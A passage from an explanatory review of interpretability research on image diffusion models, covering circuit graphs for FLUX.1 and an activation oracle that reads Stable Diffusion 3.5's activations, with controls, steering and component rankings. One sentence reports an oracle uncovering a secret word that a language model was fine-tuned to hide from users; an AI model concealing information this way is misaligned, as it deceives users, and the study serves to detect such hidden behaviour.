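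- Doing both produced a cat in 36.1%, even though the multipliers were weaker than in the other two tests.

The paper's first version reported that the combined change worked with every starting noise tried, so the larger blind test weakened that claim considerably. The test still supports the idea that replacing a dog with a cat requires more than removing the dog. But it multiplied the suppressor by −30, which turns a push away from cats into a stronger push toward them. Setting the suppressor to zero would better test whether its normal activity keeps cats out of the image.

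A graph can also help researchers choose between features that look alike. Two image features, one in block 11 and one in block 12, fire on reflections, and the block 11 feature was by far the largest contributor to the one in block 12. Among images where suppressing a feature removed or weakened the reflection, the water or mirror stayed intact in 86.4% for the block 11 feature and 37.5% for the block 12 feature. As a control, the researchers suppressed two other block 11 features whose contributions were about 1% as large, and none of the 85 images changed.

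Finding a relevant feature doesn't guarantee control over the image. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", the researchers found text features that represent emptiness and amplified them 30-fold. The cat was absent from 12.5% of the images, compared with 8.75% without amplification. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat every time. The researchers infer that the text stream represents the negation correctly but that this information doesn't reach the image stream.

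### What the graphs leave out

For 86 targets from the case studies, the researchers calculated how much of each target's preactivation, excluding the constant part, came from each kind of source.

| Source | Image features as targets | Text features as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the graph | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| Errors | 30.1% | 3.5% |
| Text vectors and noisy latent | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| Small contributions left out | 7.5% | 0.7% |
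| Removed when simplifying the graph | 4.4% | 5.8% |

The errors include what the transcoders failed to reproduce and the contributions of features that the program did not trace further. For image features, the graph therefore explains less than half of the quantity in terms of features that researchers can inspect. The graph also does not separately show the prompt's influence through FLUX.1's pooled CLIP vector, because that vector affects the blocks through scaling and gating factors, which the graph treats as fixed.

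To check the graphs against the original FLUX.1 [schnell], the researchers removed 30 influential features from each graph, one at a time, and measured the effect on the others. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.69 for graphs of image features and 0.56 for graphs of text features (1 would be a perfect ranking), so the predictions are useful but far from exact. This test is better evidence about normal operation than the large interventions because it removes each feature's actual contribution without multiplying it. The corresponding correlations were 0.64 in FLUX.1 [dev] and 0.57 in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

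The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. A graph can show that information from "red" reached the cup, but not why the cup's image tokens attended to that word, which may be the most important part of explaining attribute binding. Attention can matter a great deal, as in the small transformer that places two objects, where one head turns a relation word into a pattern of positions.

The analysis covers only the first 16 of FLUX.1's 57 blocks. It leaves out the last three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks, so the graphs explain features but do not show how later blocks use them.

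The researchers found their case studies by exploring roughly 2,000 features. They later tested most of the cases on larger sets of prompts, with 4,099 blind judgments across ten experiments, but five of the experiments relied on one annotator's labels. They did not compare their edits with SAE steering methods that use other dictionaries. The success rates are for cases they selected, so a feature chosen at random may be harder to explain or control.

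## Answering questions from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5

Researchers have to name the features in FLUX.1's circuit graphs by looking at pictures. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) instead trained a language model, the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, to answer questions about the finished picture from Stable Diffusion 3.5's activations partway through generation. For example, it can be asked what color a letter will be.

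The idea comes from research on language models, where an activation oracle is a model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) applied one to a model that had been fine-tuned to get users to guess the word "tree" without saying the word itself, and the oracle revealed it. An oracle accepts any question, without the new labels and training that a linear probe needs for each property.

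### Turning 1,024 image tokens into 64 vectors

The target model is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the oracle is built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters. At 512 × 512 pixels, the generator has 1,024 image tokens of 1,536 numbers each. Feeding them all to the language model would be expensive, so a small network compresses them first:

1. It arranges the tokens in their 32 × 32 grid and reduces each vector to 768 numbers.
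2. Two stages of convolutions shrink the grid to 16 × 16 and then to 8 × 8.
3. A linear layer turns each of the 64 remaining vectors into 4,096 numbers, the size that Llama uses.
4. The program rescales these vectors and puts them in place of 64 placeholder tokens in front of the question.

Each of the 64 vectors corresponds to a region of 64 × 64 pixels, though the convolutions also mix in information from neighboring regions.

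Yamamoto and colleagues trained the compression network alone for the first 1,000 training steps, then together with a LoRA for Llama. They started with the network alone so that Llama would not learn to ignore its vectors while they were still meaningless. The activations come from the prompted pass, after blocks 8, 14 and 20 of the generator's 24. They trained a separate oracle for each of denoising steps 6, 13 and 21 out of 28. At step 6, the latent is still mostly noise, with a noise weight of 0.913. The weight falls to 0.765 at step 13 and 0.465 at step 21.

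### Questions about what the prompt says and leaves open

The training data come from 500,000 prompts, each used to generate one picture. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Luna wrote two kinds of questions and their answers. PromptQA questions cover things the prompt specifies, such as what a person is repairing. ImplicitQA questions cover visible details the prompt doesn't specify, such as the color of the letter for the prompt "capital letter a". Nearly every picture has two PromptQA questions and three ImplicitQA questions, for a total of 2,499,010 question-answer pairs.

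To remove questions that are easy to answer without seeing anything, GPT-5.6 Luna tried to answer each picture-specific question from its wording alone, and the program replaced those it answered confidently and correctly. This removed 76,155 PromptQA pairs and 12,623 ImplicitQA pairs. The filter was more lenient for ImplicitQA, where it replaced a question only if the confidence was high, not just medium.

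### Accuracy partway through generation

The test used 1,000 new prompts with 3,000 questions of each kind. For comparison, a vision-language model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, answered the same questions from the predicted image at the same step. In two controls, the oracle received either no activations or activations from a different generation.

The table shows the accuracies at step 6, as judged by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The paper plots the results for the later steps but doesn't give exact figures.

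| Input at step 6 | PromptQA | ImplicitQA |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle without activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Oracle with shuffled activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Vision-language model with the predicted image | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Oracle with the correct activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The oracle also had the highest accuracy of the four at steps 13 and 21. Its PromptQA accuracy stayed about the same across steps, while its ImplicitQA accuracy tended to rise. The vision-language model was furthest behind at the early steps, when the predicted image is blurry.

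The oracle had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on about 2.5 million questions about this generator's pictures, while the vision-language model had no special training on blurry predictions. Part of the gap may therefore come from that training rather than from information missing from the predicted image. Fine-tuning the vision-language model on the same questions would separate these two explanations.

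### Whether the oracle only guesses well

The oracle could also recover part of the prompt from the activations and then describe a typical picture for it. If the prompt mentions a doctor, "a white coat" is a good guess about the clothing.

Similar doubts apply to oracles for language models. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested a LatentQA reader on factual questions, such as a country's currency. Averaged over six question sets, the reader was right 64% of the time with Llama's activations, and an ordinary Llama given only the input text did equally well. The researchers could also reconstruct much of the input from the activations. When the reader had knowledge that the target model lacked, it often answered from its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls input reconstruction a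 text-inversion confound and reports that it makes oracles hard to evaluate.

Yamamoto and colleagues ran several controls for this. With shuffled activations, the oracle scored 37.5% on ImplicitQA, which is how well it can do from general habits alone. They also gave the full prompt to a language model, and the prompt and predicted image to the vision-language model. Both models answered roughly 80% to 90% of PromptQA questions correctly, far more than the oracle, but the oracle beat them at every step on ImplicitQA, which asks about details the prompt leaves unspecified. The oracle's ImplicitQA accuracy also improved at later steps while its accuracy on the prompt's content did not, which also suggests that its ImplicitQA answers don't come only from recovering the prompt.

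The two models that received the prompt were not trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, so they could not have learned which coats, rooms or camera angles it tends to produce. A language model fine-tuned on the same question-answer pairs, with prompts in place of activations, would be a stricter control.

Another concern is that GPT-5.6 Luna might prefer wording like its own, since it both wrote the reference answers and judged the oracle's answers in the main experiments. The step 6 results in the table address this, because Gemini ranked the methods in the same order. The two judges agreed on 91.9% of the oracle's PromptQA answers and 90.2% of its ImplicitQA answers. Gemini still used the references written by GPT-5.6 Luna, so any mistakes in them could affect its judgments too. No people checked the judgments, and in the baseball bat experiment on FLUX.1, human annotators disagreed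 considerably with a model's labels.

Yamamoto and colleagues trained on only one generator, with one random seed. A study they describe, released a month earlier by Dahary and colleagues, gives some independent support. Dahary and colleagues trained a reader for the text tokens of a joint-attention transformer, using pictures of single people, and found substantial information about the final image at early steps. This also fits the finding of Baek and colleagues that a word's key in FLUX.1 can reveal whether its object will appear.

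### Properties that become readable early and late

To find out when different properties become readable, Yamamoto and colleagues divided the ImplicitQA questions into 12 categories. The oracle's accuracy changed little between steps 6 and 21 for:

- the arrangement of objects and whether a given object is present
- lighting
- viewpoint

Accuracy rose much more for texture, color, clothing and hair, and the exact identity of objects. Accuracy on materials and colors rose mainly between steps 6 and 13, and accuracy on the number of objects mainly between steps 13 and 21. Layout emerged early, as Tinaz and colleagues also found with sparse autoencoders in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

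High accuracy at step 6 suggests that the activations already contain the information. The paper acknowledges that low accuracy is ambiguous, because the oracle may fail to extract information that is there. A small rise in accuracy after step 6 is also ambiguous, because questions about presence usually have a yes-or-no answer and guessing may already do well at step 6. Breaking down the shuffled control by category would show how much of the early accuracy comes from guessing, but the paper does not do this.

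Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) found a somewhat different timeline by changing the prompt during denoising, in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*. They started with a neutral prompt, such as one for a photo of a person, switched partway to a prompt that added a concept, such as "old", and measured how often the concept appeared in the finished picture. Across five generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, style, weather, time of day and color had to be added early. Age and gender could be added around the middle, and accessories later still. On a scale from 1 at the start of denoising to 0 at the end, the success rate in Stable Diffusion 3.5 fell to half when the switch came at 0.69 for physical traits and at 0.53 for accessories.

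Lighting and weather come early in both timelines, but color is early in one and late in the other. The methods measure different things: switching the prompt shows when a new word can no longer change the picture, while the oracle shows when a detail the prompt didn't specify can be read from the activations. The results would also be compatible if the generator settled most colors between steps 6 and 13, when the oracle's accuracy on color rose most.

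### Steering through the oracle

Even correct answers don't show that the generator uses the information. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) gives an example from Qwen-Image-2.1, which uses a language model as its text encoder. For 140 of 150 factual questions, the start of the correct answer was among the ten most probable tokens read from the vectors passed to the denoising transformer, but the generator did not write the correct answer in the picture for any of them.

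Yamamoto and colleagues therefore used the oracle to change images. Because gradients can pass from its answers back into the generator, they could train a LoRA for the generator that makes a desired answer more likely. For a pencil sketch, one question asks for the medium, with "Pencil" as the desired answer $a^+$ and "Photography" as the undesired one $a^-$. The loss for each question is

$$\mathcal L = \mathrm{softplus}\bigl(-(\ell(a^+)-\ell(a^-))\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{softplus}(x)=\ln(1+e^x),$$

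where $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood per token that the oracle gives to an answer. If $\ell$ is −2 for "Pencil" and −1 for "Photography", the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the two values, it falls to 0.31. A second loss term keeps the answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is, close to the originals.

An oracle that relied on meaningless patterns would probably reward changes to the activations that don't show in the picture. To test for this, the researchers trained LoRAs through the oracle for eight attributes, including watercolor, sepia, golden-hour light and rain, and asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether each picture had the attribute. For comparison, they also trained LoRAs through the vision-language model and with Concept Sliders, a method that learns an edit from a pair of opposing phrases. Because a method can succeed by replacing the whole picture, they compared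 success at the same limit on DreamSim, a perceptual distance between the edited and original images.

| Method | DreamSim up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 0.164 | 0.273 | 0.312 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.168 | 0.566 | 0.758 |
| Oracle | 0.406 | 0.676 | 0.812 |

At the tightest limit, the oracle was best for seven of the eight attributes. The exception was a minimal composition with a plain background, where the oracle succeeded in 31% of images and Concept Sliders succeeded in 44%. The difference between the two was largest for watercolor, where the oracle succeeded in 84% of images and Concept Sliders in 19%.

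The lead over Concept Sliders at that limit may be partly due to the choice of strengths. The oracle's LoRAs were tested at six strengths, starting at half the training strength, while Concept Sliders were tested at only four, starting at full training strength. If no strength both stayed within the limit and improved the success rate, the unedited picture counted as the result. This happened to Concept Sliders with pencil sketches, where a weaker slider might have done better. For all methods, the same 32 prompts per attribute were used to choose the strength and measure the result, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

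The edits are still good evidence that the oracle responds to activations that affect the picture. They don't show which parts of the generator normally produce a watercolor, because the LoRA changes the generator's weights.

### Ranking 1,375 components

Yamamoto and colleagues looked for those parts by scoring 1,375 components in the first 21 blocks. Most are attention heads, each split into what it draws from text tokens and what it draws from image tokens, and the rest are MLPs and attention biases. The scores come from attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component, because patching them all separately would take a great many runs.

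The method generates two pictures from the same noise with prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "red door" and "blue door". If $\hat a_a$ and $\hat a_b$ are the oracle's answers for the two runs, it measures

$$M = \ell(\hat a_a) - \ell(\hat a_b).$$

The score of component $c$ is

$$\text{score}_c = \bigl(w_c^{a} - w_c^{b}\bigr)\cdot \bar g_c ,$$

where $w_c^a$ and $w_c^b$ are the component's outputs in the two runs, and $\bar g_c$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to that output, averaged over 32 points between the two runs' inputs. The averaging helps because a gradient at a single point can be misleading in a nonlinear network. Suppose a component's outputs differ by $(2,-1)$ and the average gradient is $(0.5, 0.2)$. Changing its output from the blue run's value to the red run's should then raise $M$ by about 0.8.

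The scores only estimate the effect on the oracle's answers, so the researchers also tested them on finished pictures. For the components ranked highest at step 6, they replaced the outputs in one run with those from the other at all 28 steps. The test covered five attributes, with 16 new pairs of prompts for each. The random components used for comparison were of the same kinds but came from outside the oracle's top 64.

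| Components ranked by | Top 4 swapped | Top 8 | Top 16 | Top 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.5% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Vision-language model | 32.5% | 38.8% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| Oracle | 56.2% | 65.0% | 81.2% | 86.3% |

Swapping about 2% of the components was thus usually enough to change the attribute. The oracle's advantage over the vision-language model varied by attribute. With 32 components, both rankings changed the door's color in 87.5% of pairs, but the oracle's ranking changed the rendering style, such as oil painting or watercolor, in 87.5% of pairs, compared with 12.5% for the vision-language model's.

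MLPs in the early blocks, especially block 0, ranked high for every attribute, so the swaps don't show that the components are specific to one attribute. These layers process the partly denoised image almost directly, so copying their outputs at every step may bring over much of the other picture along with its style.

Another experiment tested specificity by training the steering LoRA on only eight components. The table compares the top eight components for the target attribute with the top eight for the picture's main subject and with eight random components. Each value is based on 200 images.

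| Change | Random | Top eight for main subject | Top eight for the target attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red door to blue | 9.5% | 24.5% | 33.0% |
| Dry to wet | 4.0% | 6.5% | 12.0% |
| Vivid to grayscale | 0.0% | 9.0% | 33.0% |
| Photograph to oil painting | 19.0% | 27.5% | 59.5% |

The attribute's own components worked best in every row, so the ranking contains information about specific attributes. But the components for the main subject also worked better than the random ones, which suggests that some of the effect comes from components that matter for pictures in general.

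The most influential blocks also varied. For the color of a door, block 14 had the largest share of the positive scores at all three steps. For rendering style and saturation, block 0 had a larger share than block 14 by step 21. For the main subject and wetness, blocks 0 and 14 together had a smaller share.

Attention to text tokens contributed less to the scores as denoising progressed. The text share fell similarly in the graphs for this model family and FLUX.1. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the generator starts to rely on the image it has already formed instead of the prompt.
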